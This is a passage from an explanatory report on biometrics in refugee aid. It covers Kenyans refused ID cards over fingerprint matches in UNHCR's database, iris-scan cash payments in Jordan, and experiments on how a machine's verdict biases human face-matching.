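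A fingerprint match in the refugee database led to a refusal even if the applicant met the conditions for citizenship. Amina Saida's parents took her to Dadaab in 2006, when she was two. She applied for an identity card in 2022 and showed the registrar both parents' Kenyan cards. She told Okata that the registrar said her fingerprints were in the refugee database and that she could not have a card because she was from Somalia. The bureau also refused Hamdi Muhumed Mohamed, who was born in Garissa County in 1998. He had his birth certificate, his mother's identity card, his late father's death certificate, his school results and a waiting card, according to his affidavit, which is summarised in the judgment in his case, *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (Kenya Law, 2025).

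According to *Biometric purgatory*, the law on registering persons did not provide for applicants already in the refugee database. A registrar who believed an applicant therefore had no procedure for acting on that belief. One man who had a Kenyan card but had also registered as a refugee told Coda Story, "You can't bypass the power of that fingerprint."

Without an identity card, a Kenyan adult cannot open a bank account, register a SIM card, vote or take a formal job. One man interviewed by Human Rights Watch could not take up a full engineering scholarship in Turkey because he had no passport. Another completed a teaching degree in 2018 and has since worked as a low-paid private tutor while former classmates became head teachers. Police also detain people at checkpoints for having no card. According to The Elephant's *Project Profile* (2026), Alaso Shale Ibrahim, 66, went to Dadaab in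 January 2024 because her sister was dying, and stayed three months for fear of arrest on the way home. A relative eventually paid bribes to get her back.

### Farrah Uleh and his family

The best-documented individual case is that of Farrah Budhul Uleh, whom The Elephant interviewed in Garissa. He got his first Kenyan identity card in 1988, aged 21, and a replacement in 1996. In May 2009, during a drought the government had declared a national disaster, he was responsible for a household of 11, including three disabled children. He took them to Dadaab, about 176 kilometres away.

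The family registered there on 17 May 2009. A UNHCR employee asked about their background and took photographs and fingerprints. Uleh said they had fled fighting in southern Somalia, though he had never visited the country, and kept his Kenyan card hidden. His refugee card gives his name as Salat Dahir Aden and his nationality as Somali. Because the names differed, his fingerprints were probably the clearest link between the two identities.

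In October 2023, Uleh went to a government service centre in Garissa and reported his Kenyan card lost. According to The Elephant, people in his position made such reports to find out whether their fingerprints were in the refugee database. Staff took his fingerprints and gave him a temporary document. When he returned later that month, an official told him the government had revoked his card because his fingerprints were in that database. The Elephant found that officials had deactivated the card, which made it useless but did not legally end his citizenship. He went before a vetting committee in June 2024 and received a new card in August 2025.

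Uleh said that his whole family was in UNHCR's database but that the search caused trouble only for him, his first-born and his third-born. His son Masud, who was 14 when they registered, applied for a card twice in 2018 and was refused both times. He got his card in June 2023 with help from paralegals. Masud's youngest brother applied in January 2023, received a card that June and joined the army in August. Another member of the family replaced a lost card the same year without difficulty.

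Nobody has explained the difference. UNHCR may not have captured usable prints from everyone, or the registration bureau may not have searched the refugee records every time. The search seems to have missed other people too. Officials told Adan Abdi Gase in 2019 that he was not in the refugee database, and in 2020 he discovered that he was, according to *Project Profile*. So a search that found no match did not show that someone had never registered as a refugee, and whether a double-registered person could get a card depended partly on chance.

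### A correct match and a false nationality

The system correctly identified the man who got a Kenyan card in 1988 and the man who registered at Dadaab in 2009 as the same person. His refugee record listed the wrong nationality, which more accurate matching could not have corrected.

The false nationality in UNHCR's database came from Uleh's own testimony, which staff recorded when they asked where he came from. Fourteen years later he told another official something different, and the government acted on the earlier account. A registrar had reason to be wary, because Uleh had lied to one agency and gained from it. The Elephant found that he was still receiving aid as a refugee in May 2025. But his Kenyan card was older than the Dadaab camps and was issued 21 years before he had any reason to claim refuge from Somalia. An official who compared the dates of the two records and his motives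 for each claim would have had good grounds to trust the Kenyan one, or at least to arrange a prompt hearing.

There is much less reason to believe a refugee record when an adult registered the person as a child. Amina Saida was two and made no statement of her own, so the registrar who told her that she was from Somalia was repeating what someone else had told UNHCR. The registrar seems to have trusted the recorded nationality because the fingerprint match was reliable, but the only evidence for this is Amina Saida's account of the conversation. The registrar may instead have been following a rule that any match meant refusal.

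The government was more sceptical about the refugee register as a whole. According to Lepapa, John Burugu, a former refugee commissioner, said in November 2024 that the government could not fully confirm that UNHCR's figures represented the actual refugee population. He was talking about totals, but a government that doubts how many people in the register are refugees has little reason to treat one person's entry as proof of foreign nationality.

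Most of the officials who refused the cards were government registrars, so the case is better evidence of what can happen to aid data after an agency shares it than of how aid workers treat a database match. At Dadaab, UNHCR's staff had often accepted what people told them, and some people The Elephant interviewed said nobody had asked them any questions. Thousands of people were arriving from a country at war, most of them probably without papers, and staff had few other ways to establish where someone came from.

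### Whether anyone checked at registration

UNHCR has given conflicting accounts of whether anyone compared refugees' fingerprints with the national register during enrolment. In 2006, a Kenyan official said the system would detect anyone who had already registered as a Kenyan, and UNHCR's website describes such a check. In 2009, the agency told Human Rights Watch by email that cross-referencing had taken place during registration in 2008 and 2009. But its spokesperson Faith Kasina later told The Elephant there had been no cross-matching. UNHCR had not answered The Elephant's questions about the earlier statements by the time it published.

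UNHCR's more recent explanation to Human Rights Watch may reconcile some of this. If the registration bureau took its own prints when it processed refugee cards, it could have run the comparison without UNHCR. Two government refugee officers, one who registered refugees and one who assessed asylum claims, also told Lepapa that refugees' fingerprints may be checked against Kenyan records.

Uleh had held a Kenyan identity card for two decades when he was registered in May 2009, so a working check should have found him. Either nobody ran one, or it missed him, or the bureau did not have his old prints in a form that a computer could search. Kenyans give their fingerprints for an identity card only at 18, so a check would have missed most children, and even a perfect search would have found nothing for Masud or Amina Saida.

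### The vetting committees

The government's remedy is a new hearing, in which a committee questions the applicant, examines documents and decides whether the person is Kenyan. If so, the government is supposed to remove the person from the refugee database and issue a card.

An attempt at vetting in 2016 failed. The main exercise began in November 2019 in Garissa and Wajir. Crowds queued for days and some people travelled more than 400 miles, according to Coda Story. Many young men stayed away because they feared interrogation by security agents looking for al-Shabaab members. Officials also did not reach every location in time.

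The committees asked applicants for documents and the fingerprints of "sponsors", apparently relatives who could support the claim. Haki na Sheria and other petitioners later complained in court that some committees demanded grandparents' identity cards and birth certificates. Panels in a later round consisted of local administrators, security and intelligence officers, registration officials and elders, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *State resumes vetting exercise for double registered persons*.

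Landinfo describes in more detail how committees vet ordinary Somali applicants. The committees have no guidelines, so members can ask whatever they like. Clan and language count heavily, and applicants recite their male ancestors. An applicant who speaks neither Swahili nor English, the languages of Kenyan schools, raises suspicion. Interviews last ten minutes at most. People who fail may get no written decision or reasons, but they can try again. Members who are not Somali usually cannot judge clan or dialect, so they rely on the elders. Landinfo's sources agreed that bribes and clan loyalty could sway committee members. The panels for double-registered people have similar members, so they probably share some of these weaknesses.

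Still, the committees consider evidence that registrars had disregarded. An elder who has known a family for decades is a better source than a fingerprint database on where its children were born. But the elder may also refuse to vouch for a Kenyan from another clan. One of Landinfo's sources, a lawyer who has followed the issue for years, said that members of some clans could get cards even if they came from Somalia, while Kenyans from other clans could not.

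The results suggest that the refugee records were usually wrong about the people who contested them. The Garissa committee handled about 20,000 cases and, according to the petitioners in the later court case, cleared 14,762, or roughly three-quarters. More than 4,000 of the others were incomplete, for instance because they lacked UNHCR documents or needed further intelligence checks. Excluding these incomplete cases, the committee cleared about nine in ten. People with strong claims were probably more likely to come forward, and some may have paid to be cleared, so these shares do not apply to everyone in the refugee database. But they are high enough to show that a match was poor grounds for refusing a card without a hearing.

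People cleared by a committee could still wait years for identity cards. In October 2020 the government announced that it had vetted 14,000 people and would carry out further checks before issuing cards, according to KBC's *14,000 Kenyans delisted from UNHCR database* (2020). It issued the first large batch in January 2022, more than two years after the vetting began. The director of national registration apologised and blamed legal hurdles, according to Hajir's *14,000 Kenyans in refugee camps to get ID cards* (2022). In August 2023 some people vetted in 2019 were still waiting, and an official blamed "anomalies" in their documents, according to The Standard's *Government commence process to de-register Kenyans from UNHCR*.

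The published figures are hard to compare because they count different steps.

| People | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least 40,000 | Kenyans in the refugee database | Petitioners, in The Elephant |
| 14,762 | People cleared by vetting in Garissa | Petition, in Kenya Law |
| 4,952 | People cleared by vetting in Wajir | Petition, in Kenya Law |
| 12,500 | People who had regained their nationality by January 2022, with 1,500 more in process | Hajir |
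| At least 12,000 | Kenyans removed from proGres with UNHCR's help | UNHCR, in The Elephant |
| At least 14,000 | Kenyans cleared from the refugee database since 2019 | Refugee commissioner, in Okata |

The petitioners' figures add up to 19,714 people cleared by vetting, though their written submissions give 4,592 for Wajir instead of 4,952. Either total is at least 5,000 higher than the 14,000 that the refugee commissioner, Mercy Mwasaru, reported in 2026. Mwasaru also said that 26,000 citizens remained. Her two figures add up to exactly 40,000, the old estimate, so she may have subtracted the number cleared from it. If so, the number still waiting is as uncertain as that estimate.

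### The High Court judgment

In August 2021 Haki na Sheria and three double-registered people, Hamdi Muhumed Mohamed, Sahal Abdi Amin and Deka Muktar Gure, sued the attorney general, the interior minister, the director of national registration, the refugee commissioner and UNHCR. Sahal said his uncle had registered him at a Dadaab camp in 2003, when he was eight. He later qualified as a teacher, and a vetting committee cleared him in August 2020. Deka, a divorced mother, had registered herself to get food and medical care, and she received her clearance letter in June 2021. Sahal and Deka were still in the refugee database when Justice J. N. Onyiego decided the case at Garissa on 21 January 2025.

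The government acknowledged that double registration existed and said it was resolving the problem through vetting. It argued that the petitioners had caused their own misfortune and came to court with "unclean hands", because posing as a refugee to get aid was a crime. It also argued that court orders would interfere with its duty to keep accurate registers, and that it needed ample time to confirm that everyone it removed from the refugee database was Kenyan. It relied on the Gedi case, in which the High Court had refused similar requests in 2014.

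The judge accepted that people had lied about their status but rejected the government's conclusion. He held that they had lied to survive because the government had not provided food, water, shelter or health care, and that the agencies that registered them should have checked more carefully. He also held that registering as refugees could not take away the citizenship they held by birth. He found that the government had breached the constitutional right to prompt and fair administrative action by not explaining why it kept people in the refugee database after its own committees had cleared them.

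The judge ordered the government to remove Amin and Gure from the refugee database immediately and to give them their identity documents within 60 days. The government also had 60 days to remove everyone else whom the vetting committees had cleared. For people still awaiting a hearing, it had 60 days to set up or revive committees and six months to begin vetting and report its progress to the court.

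The judge declined to declare people citizens without proper vetting, because he held that the court had no power to do so. He noted that Mohamed had produced his birth certificate and his parents' documents, and he declared the failure to give him a card or an explanation unconstitutional. But he declared only Amin and Gure to be Kenyan citizens, and they are the only two for whom the judgment describes clearance letters. The court thus gave the final say to the vetting committee. A birth certificate and a parent's card were still not enough by themselves to overcome a match with the refugee database.

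The petitioners lost their claim about data sharing. They argued that UNHCR had collected sensitive data from vulnerable people without informed consent and passed it to the government without telling them or assessing the risks. The judge compared UNHCR and the refugee department to "twin brothers or sisters" who share information for policy and planning, and found that the petitioners had not proved a specific breach. He also struck out an expert report from Privacy International because nobody had asked the court's permission to submit it. The judge did not discuss Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, so the ruling settles little about whether such sharing would be lawful today.

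UNHCR did not take part in the case, which The Elephant attributes to the agency's immunity from national courts. The judge still ordered the attorney general and the interior minister to "direct and compel" both the refugee commissioner and UNHCR to remove Amin and Gure. It is unclear how a Kenyan minister could compel an agency with immunity, but the government may not need to, since its own staff now manage refugee registration.

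The judgment also leaves a criminal penalty in place. The Refugees Act of 2021 makes it an offence for a citizen to knowingly register as a refugee, punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 shillings, or both. As of April 2024, Gitahi knew of no charges under this provision, and UNHCR says it persuaded the government not to prosecute. Someone considering vetting might still hesitate to admit the offence in front of police and intelligence officers.

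### Compliance since the judgment

The 60-day deadline passed on 22 March 2025. Haki na Sheria told The Elephant in January 2026 that, as far as it knew, the government had vetted no one in those 60 days. Limited vetting began in October 2025 in Dadaab and the Masalani area and was continuing in January. The organisation knew of none in Wajir, Turkana, Nairobi or Isiolo, where many double-registered people live. It said the government had relied on a public announcement instead of contacting people directly, and it had no figures for how many had left the refugee database.

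Some people received cards in 2025, including Uleh, Adan Abdi Gase and Alaso Shale Ibrahim. The Elephant reports that those vetted in 2024 got their cards the following year. The judgment may have sped this up, but the vetting came before it, and people cleared in 2019 had also waited two years or more.

In April 2026 Mwasaru told Okata that the work took time because several agencies, including the intelligence service, had to take part to prevent fraud. Adan Gure, who had followed his wife and children into the camp, told Okata that he was one of the 14,000 people already removed from the refugee database. Officials vetted him in 2020 and promised him a card within three months, but he was still waiting more than five years later.

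The government's refugee department closed about 38,000 individual records in December 2025, according to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Kenya* (2026). This figure does not show compliance, although it is close to the 40,000 Kenyans thought to be in the database. UNHCR attributes the closures to general registration and data verification and gives no number for citizens. Refugee departments also close files when people die, leave or stop renewing their registration. Mwasaru's statement four months later that 26,000 citizens remained suggests that most of the closed records belonged to other people. The closures do show that the department can remove entries in large numbers.

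Double registration now also affects refugees. UNHCR reports that in 2025, resettlement countries asked for additional checks on refugees flagged as possibly registered twice, which delayed their departure. The agency wants the Kenyan government to resolve these queries faster.

The future of vetting is uncertain. In early 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the special vetting of ordinary identity card applicants from groups such as Kenyan Somalis. In *Kenya Government Must Not Replicate Discriminatory, Arbitrary Nature of Vetting* (2025), Haki na Sheria welcomed the government's admission that the practice was discriminatory but warned that the new guidelines could repeat it. In *Pastoralist communities in Kilifi decry discrimination in issuance of IDs*, Okwembah reports that herders in Kilifi County have since complained that registrars still vet them rigorously despite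 the president's directive. The reform could both help and harm double-registered people. It would spare their children an arbitrary interview, but under the 2025 judgment they themselves still rely on a vetting committee to get out of the refugee database.

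## Refugees whom the scanner does not recognise, in Jordan and Kenya

Some refugees in Jordan have trouble collecting cash because the scanner at the bank does not recognise them, whereas double-registered Kenyans got into difficulty because the fingerprint search did. UNHCR's records are correct and a payment is waiting, but the machine pays nothing until a scan works. Some of these failures are false non-matches, and in others the camera never gets a usable picture of the eye.

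### From registration to the cash machine

UNHCR says it began paying refugees in Jordan by iris scan in June 2012, in a pilot with 200 Syrians. Cairo Amman Bank had already put iris scanners in its cash machines by 2008, according to *Digital identity, biometrics and inclusion in humanitarian responses to refugee crises* (Holloway, Al Masri and Abu Yahia, 2021), a study for the think tank ODI.

UNHCR controls the first steps of cash aid to refugees in Jordan. According to its leaflet for them, *Biometrics* (2022), the agency scans the irises of everyone over five "with healthy eyes". The technology comes from IrisGuard, a private company that won $3.3 million in UNHCR contracts between 2014 and 2018. UNHCR keeps the iris templates on a server it runs. It also decides which families receive cash and lists one "cash collector" for each.

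When a payment is ready, the collector goes to a Cairo Amman Bank machine and looks into the camera. Software compares the scan with UNHCR's database and sends a confirmation, and the bank releases the money. Neither the bank nor IrisGuard has access to the stored iris data. UNHCR keeps the money in a sub-account of its own bank account, so it can take back anything not collected in time.

Supermarkets in the camps use a similar system, EyePay, which IrisGuard developed and WFP introduced in 2016. Liz describes it in *IrisGuard, the World Food Programme, and the UN Refugee Agency*, an essay hostile to all three. The system checks the shopper's iris against UNHCR's database and then the account balance with the financial company.

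Refugees present no card or number when they pay or withdraw cash this way, so the software has no single entry to compare the scan with and probably runs a one-to-many search. This needs a stricter threshold than verification, which compares the scan with one entry, but with irises it should cause few extra rejections if the image is good. Image quality matters more, and it depends on the person's eye, the camera and the light.

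A refugee who gets no money from the cash machine can't easily tell what went wrong. The camera may not have captured the eye, the connection to UNHCR's server may be down, UNHCR may not have deposited the money yet, or the machine may have run out of notes. Only the first is a biometric failure, but refugees' complaints often cover all four.

### Interviews and surveys

Between February and April 2021, Holloway and colleagues interviewed 45 refugees living outside the camps, 40 of them Syrian. They interviewed by telephone because of Covid-19. They recruited through a Facebook group for refugees paid by iris scan, and through the contacts of those who responded. People with a grievance had more reason to volunteer, so the sample can't show how common problems are. It may also understate the worst cases, because everyone in it had received aid by iris scan at some point, and people who don't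 use social media, who are probably older on average, had little chance of taking part.

Of the 45, 29 preferred a bank card, ten preferred the iris scan, and six gave no preference because they felt they had no choice. Those who wanted a card said that a relative could use it for them, that the scanners often failed, and that a PIN seemed just as safe. Most of those who had no trouble with the scanner still preferred the card. The ten who preferred the scan either did not understand how to use a card or feared losing it, forgetting the PIN, or having the machine keep the card after three wrong attempts. For them, the scan had the benefit UNHCR claims, which is that an iris cannot be lost or forgotten.

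Several interviewees described spending hours, and sometimes days, going from machine to machine until one accepted their iris. Bank staff told one interviewee to come back when the machine was in the shade. Another said people in the queue let card users go first because using a card takes so little time.

Larger surveys for UNHCR confirm that repeated attempts were common. One survey, cited by Holloway and colleagues, found that in October 2020 half of respondents needed an average of 4 to 7 attempts to scan their iris and withdraw cash. If each attempt had the same chance of success and people kept trying until one worked, that chance was between 1 in 7 and 1 in 4. Close to half of respondents also needed two or more trips.

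The next survey, Samuel Hall's *Multi-purpose cash assistance 2021 Mid-Year Post Distribution Monitoring Report* (2021), covered 636 recipients by telephone. The share who reported difficulty withdrawing their money rose from 20% in October 2020 to 25% in August 2021, and the most common difficulty was having to scan repeatedly. The 20% is hard to reconcile with the finding that half of respondents needed at least four attempts that same October. Many people may have come to see repeated scanning as normal and not reported it as a difficulty, so these figures may understate how often the scanner failed.

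Only 14% of those surveyed in August 2021 wanted to receive their money another way, down from 40% the previous year. Samuel Hall, a research company, suggests that UNHCR had become better at explaining the benefits of iris scans. The figure is far below the 29 in 45 who preferred a card in the ODI study, and it comes from a larger and less self-selected sample. But the questions differed, and some of the people Holloway and colleagues interviewed said they were happy with the iris scan if it meant the aid continued. Recipients who think this way may tell a survey company working for UNHCR that the current method is fine.

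### Who fails, and how they get a card

Older people and people with eye disease have the most trouble. One man told the ODI researchers that people of his mother's generation needed half an hour to an hour at the machine, and that she had once needed eye drops before it recognised her. Another interviewee had to queue four or five times because their eyes watered so much, and once had to rest the eye overnight. A volunteer sometimes held a third person's head in position.

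The anthropologist Margie Cheesman heard similar accounts in Azraq, a refugee camp in Jordan, before the pandemic. Tech Monitor reports that the system often failed to recognise older refugees with eye problems such as cataracts, and that some feared the scans would damage their health. One woman, who had to scan her eyes for cash, food and even bread, told Cheesman that her eyes burned afterwards.

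The number of people whom the scanner could never read is uncertain. A 2017 review of the payment scheme, cited by Holloway and colleagues, found that 7% of UNHCR's 32,000 recipient families could not use it, for reasons such as cataracts or diabetes. UNHCR gave these roughly 2,200 families bank cards. A later report found that 17% of recipients were not using iris scans, but this is not a failure rate. It includes 6% who were using mobile wallets, accounts on a phone that UNHCR was then testing. The other 11% had cards, and some of them may have had cards for reasons unrelated to their eyes.

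Interviewees with poor eyesight said they needed a medical report before UNHCR would switch them to a card, and refugees reported waiting three to four months for the change. UNHCR confirmed in its 2022 leaflet that it asked for "valid medical records". It also offered to assign a relative from the same case file as an alternate collector. An informant told Holloway and colleagues in 2021 that families could change their collector, but none of the refugees they interviewed mentioned this. One woman believed she could not collect for her husband, who was often too ill after heart surgery to go to the machine.

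UNHCR did not hand out cards on request because anyone who knows the PIN can use one, so a card cannot show that the intended person collected the money. One refugee gave the example of a family that returns to Syria and leaves its card with another family, which then draws the aid. However, a medical report is a poor test of whether a scanner works, because a particular camera can fail to capture healthy eyes in bright sunlight. Failed scans would be more direct evidence, if the system records them.

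People who reported failures did not always find anyone to take responsibility. One interviewee said that when refugees complained to the bank manager, he told them that the problem was UNHCR's and that the internet was weak. Holloway and colleagues recommend settling whether IrisGuard, the bank or UNHCR must maintain the equipment. Other interviewees did not complain to UNHCR because they thought it would cut off their aid. One preferred to wait two hours at the machine rather than take that risk. Holloway and colleagues report no case in which UNHCR cut off aid because someone complained, but the fear alone could keep failures out of its records.

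A member of the Common Cash Facility, the group of agencies that pays refugees through the bank, gave the researchers a different explanation, that many problems arise because refugees try to withdraw money outside their allotted dates, when their balance is still too low. The member said they then move from machine to machine and use up the cash in those that work. One interviewee mentioned an error message about an insufficient balance, so this explains some of the complaints, but it does not explain why people needed repeated scans, the most common difficulty in UNHCR's own monitoring.

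UNHCR has since adopted quarterly payment lists, which it says give people more time to withdraw their money and staff more time to fix technical problems. If the dates caused much of the trouble, this change should have reduced it.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

Iris scans are no longer the main way UNHCR pays refugees in Jordan. UNHCR's *Basic Needs Cash Assistance Jordan Programme Assessment 2025* (2026) draws on interviews with 1,658 recipient families in September and October 2025. The table compares its results with those of UNHCR's *2024 Annual Assessment Report* (2025).

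| Payment method | Share of recipients, 2024 | Share of recipients, 2025 | Had technical problems, 2025 | Needed help to withdraw, 2025 | Received the expected amount, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile wallet | 78% | 70% | 2% | 17% | 91% |
| Iris scan | 14% | 18% | 24% | 25% | 92% |
| Bank card | 8% | 11% | 8% | 67% | 95% |

In both years, about a quarter of iris users had technical problems, and in 2025, 96% of those people said the trouble was in capturing the iris. The 2024 assessment suggests that daylight interferes with cameras installed outdoors. If so, part of the problem refugees described in 2021 still has the same cause. The survey covers a programme of 27,559 families, so roughly 5,000 families were using iris scans and about 1,200 of them had trouble.

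Iris users were about as likely as other recipients to get the expected amount. This suggests a failed scan now mostly causes delay and worry, and seldom stops people from getting their money. However, the interviewers spoke only to the person who had collected the payment, so they may have missed people who never managed to withdraw theirs.

UNHCR says it has given some people bank cards as an alternative to the iris scan. One person told interviewers that UNHCR did this after their mother's scans failed, and that it made the family's life easier. But two-thirds of card users needed help to withdraw their money, mostly because of limited mobility or difficulty using the card. This partly reflects who has the cards, since half of recipients aged 60 or over used one in 2025, up from 23% the year before.

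Non-Syrian refugees have the least choice in how they receive their money. About 80% of those living outside the camps received it by iris scan in 2025, and 21% of this group had technical problems, compared with 4% of Syrians in the camps. According to the 2024 assessment, non-Syrians lack the government documents they need to open a mobile wallet. Their legal status therefore leaves them dependent on the least reliable payment method.

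UNHCR's *Jordan Country Factsheet* (2026) says that recipients are increasingly switching from bank machines to mobile wallets. That is true over several years, but between 2024 and 2025 the two assessments show the share using wallets falling and the share using iris scans rising. Some wallet users also had to scan an iris. UNHCR's 2022 leaflet says they had to do so every month before the company released their money. Only 2% of wallet users reported technical problems in 2025, so either this check had become rare or it worked much better than the one at the bank.

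The 2024 assessment found that 68% of iris users were satisfied with the method, but the 2025 assessment gives the 2024 figure as 93% and does not explain the change. The share of users who had technical problems is more reliable because the two reports agree on it.

In 2025, 31% of recipients surveyed in the camps said they would not feel comfortable at all reporting a problem, compared with 11% elsewhere. Of those in the camps who had a complaint or comment, only 17% submitted it. The survey does not show that they feared losing their aid. Most of them used mobile wallets, so this reluctance is not specific to iris scans, but it means UNHCR can't take a low number of complaints as proof that the scanners work.

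Iris recognition is also spreading to other tasks. More than 30,000 families renewed their UNHCR documents in 2025 at self-service kiosks that use biometrics. Families outside the camps need a valid UNHCR certificate to receive cash, so a failed scan at a kiosk could eventually stop their payments if they can't renew the certificate another way. They would presumably need help from staff, who are harder to reach since UNHCR closed its registration centres in Irbid and Mafraq and halved registration staffing, according to its *Annual Results Report 2025 Jordan* (2026).

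The programme has shrunk. In August 2021 UNHCR paid more than 33,000 families outside the camps, but the 2025 assessment counted only about 7,500. Nearly 10,000 families received cash in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Jordan Times' *UNHCR Jordan reports $202 million funding gap as refugee operations continue* (2026).

### Fingerprint checks in Kakuma and Dadaab

In 2013, WFP and UNHCR introduced fingerprint checks at food distributions in Kakuma and Dadaab, Kenya's two large groups of refugee camps. Refugees showed a ration card and had a finger scanned, and the system compared the print with UNHCR's register. A fingerprint check can stop someone from using the card of a refugee who has left, which deduplication cannot do because that refugee is registered only once.

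Holloway and colleagues cite the Kenyan system as an example of how cost limits the financial gains from biometrics. But if the agencies' estimate of $1.5 million saved a month is right, the savings covered the system's cost in less than four months, so Kenya is better evidence for the financial case than against it.

Some of that saving may have been food withheld from people who were entitled to it, because a false non-match also reduces the amount an agency hands out. Suppose that, of 100 people who come to collect rations, two are using cards that belong to refugees who have left, and one is an entitled farm worker whose fingerprints have worn away. If staff turn all three away, the agency saves three rations, one of which should have gone to the farm worker's family. These numbers are invented, but any saving estimated from a drop in the amount of food distributed could also include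 rations wrongly refused.

Fingerprint scans cause problems for different people than iris scans do. Holloway and colleagues report that fingerprinting works poorly for lifelong manual labourers, older people and anyone with faint prints. Where one person collects food for a household, a worn fingertip can delay it for the whole family.

*User Journey Through Humanitarian Identification Systems*, by the research organisation Caribou, says that refugees in Kakuma have repeatedly complained that the system does not consistently recognise their biometrics, which delays their cash aid. It does not say how many people this affected or how long they waited. The complaints concern cash, not the food distributions that began using fingerprints in 2013, so they are some evidence that failed readings caused delays in Kakuma, but not that distribution staff sent entitled people away without food.

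Holloway and colleagues cite research by Iazzolino, who found that Somali refugees in Kakuma also feared the police would use biometrics to control their movements more tightly. The government was trying to send Somalis home at about the time the camp introduced biometrics. Someone with this fear might avoid arguing with an official about a failed reading, though this is an inference, not a finding they cite from Iazzolino.

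### From a failed reading to suspicion

Holloway and colleagues write that when biometric technology fails, agencies typically accuse the user of fraud before they question the technology. They base this on three earlier publications, not on their own interviews in Jordan. None of the refugees they quote describes such an accusation. Bank staff blamed the internet or the sunlight, and volunteers helped people face the camera. These accounts suggest that everyone at the machine often knew the fault was technical, even if they couldn't fix it.

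Several refugees said in interviews that they had agreed to give their biometrics because refusing would have looked suspicious. The medical report requirement is the clearest sign that UNHCR did not simply take people's word. Refugees who said that the scanner could not read their eyes had to prove it with a medical report before getting a card. This is still much milder than an accusation of fraud.

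Holloway and colleagues also retell the story of the Afghan girl whose portrait appeared on the cover of *National Geographic* in 1985. When the photographer found her years later, he did not believe her or her family until an iris scan confirmed who she was. Her scan succeeded, but the story shows the risk for someone whose scan fails when others will not accept their word without it.

Staff at a distribution point might react in the same way. Caribou warns that staff under stress and time pressure may rely too heavily on automated checks, even when their own judgement suggests a problem, and so exclude people who are entitled to aid. Caribou is describing a risk here rather than reporting a case.

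Judging by the figures from Jordan, a failed iris scan is weak grounds for suspicion. Suppose that one in 100 people at the cash machines is an impostor and that the scanner rejects every impostor. If 24% of genuine recipients also have trouble with the scan, they would outnumber the impostors by about 24 to one, so only about 4% of the people with trouble would be impostors. Repeated failure is stronger evidence, because most genuine recipients succeed in the end. But the people who keep failing tend to be old or to have eye disease, and an official can often check this by looking at them or at the age in their file.

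## Experiments on how a machine's verdict changes human judgement

An official who doubts a scanner's answer can compare the person at the desk with the photograph on file. Psychologists have tested how well people make such comparisons when a computer has already given its answer. In a typical experiment, volunteers decide whether two photographs show the same person while a screen displays the system's verdict. The experimenters know whether the faces match, so, unlike UNHCR at the Afghan return centres, they can count how often people accept a wrong verdict and how often they reject a right one.

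Most people are poor at comparing strangers' faces, even without a computer involved. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) puts the usual error rate at 10% to 20% with good photographs and above 30% with more realistic ones. Professional experience doesn't seem to help much. In a test the paper cites, passport officers as a group did no better than untrained people, and individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. An agency that asks a staff member to check a match by eye may therefore get an excellent reviewer or one who does little better than chance.

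### Sensitivity and response bias

A verdict on the screen could affect a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they tell pairs of the same person from pairs of different people. It could also affect their response bias, which is a tendency to answer "match" or "no match" whatever the pair looks like. Suppose three reviewers each judge 50 pairs of the same person and 50 pairs of different people.

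| Reviewer | "Match" on the 50 same-person pairs | "Match" on the 50 different-person pairs | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 17 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| C | 45 | 5 | 2.6 | 0 |

B finds five more true matches than A but also accepts seven more false ones. B says "match" more readily but is no better at telling faces apart, while C is.

Both measures come from H, the share of same-person pairs that a reviewer calls a match, and F, the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer wrongly calls a match:

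sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means guessing, and a negative bias means leaning towards "match".

In aid work, when reviewers lean towards "match", the effect is the same as that of a loose matching threshold. At registration, staff turn away more newcomers who are telling the truth, and at food distributions they let more impostors through.

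### Early experiments with wrong labels

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three experiments, each with 30 students. The students judged 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". It was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest. The researchers told one group to ignore the labels because some were wrong, and told another to check each pair carefully before answering.

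| Instruction | Faces | Correct with a right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check carefully | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check carefully | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels influenced even the students who were trying to ignore them. Students who checked carefully did slightly worse than chance at recognising that two people were different when the label wrongly said "same".

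For the third group, Fysh and Bindemann removed all wrong labels from the first two-thirds of the task, so that the students learned to trust the system. When wrong labels appeared in the final third, the students were less accurate with a wrong label than with a right one, by 25 percentage points for same-person pairs and 39 points for different-person pairs. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled different-person pair in that part of the task, which gave 30 answers in total.

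One possible explanation was that labels draw attention away from the faces, which would reduce sensitivity. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this on 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of the 343 who had correctly judged two pairs of celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale of certainty. Some saw no label, and others saw labels that were right half the time.

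Volunteers called 72% of same-person pairs and 25% of different-person pairs a match when the label read "same", and 66% and 17% when it read "different". Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a gap within the margin of error, while bias rose from 0.05 to 0.27. People apparently still looked at the faces but demanded less evidence for the answer the label gave. The effect was modest, since ratings shifted by an average of 0.39 of a point. The full-step shift that Howard and colleagues also describe applies only to the middle of the scale.

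Fysh and Bindemann's results fit the same explanation. For the students who checked carefully, the averages in the table give a sensitivity of about 1.0 for pairs labelled "same" and 0.9 for pairs labelled "different". Their bias was −0.5 for pairs labelled "same" and 0.1 for pairs labelled "different". These figures are approximate because they are calculated from group averages, but they again show that bias changed a lot between labels and sensitivity hardly changed.

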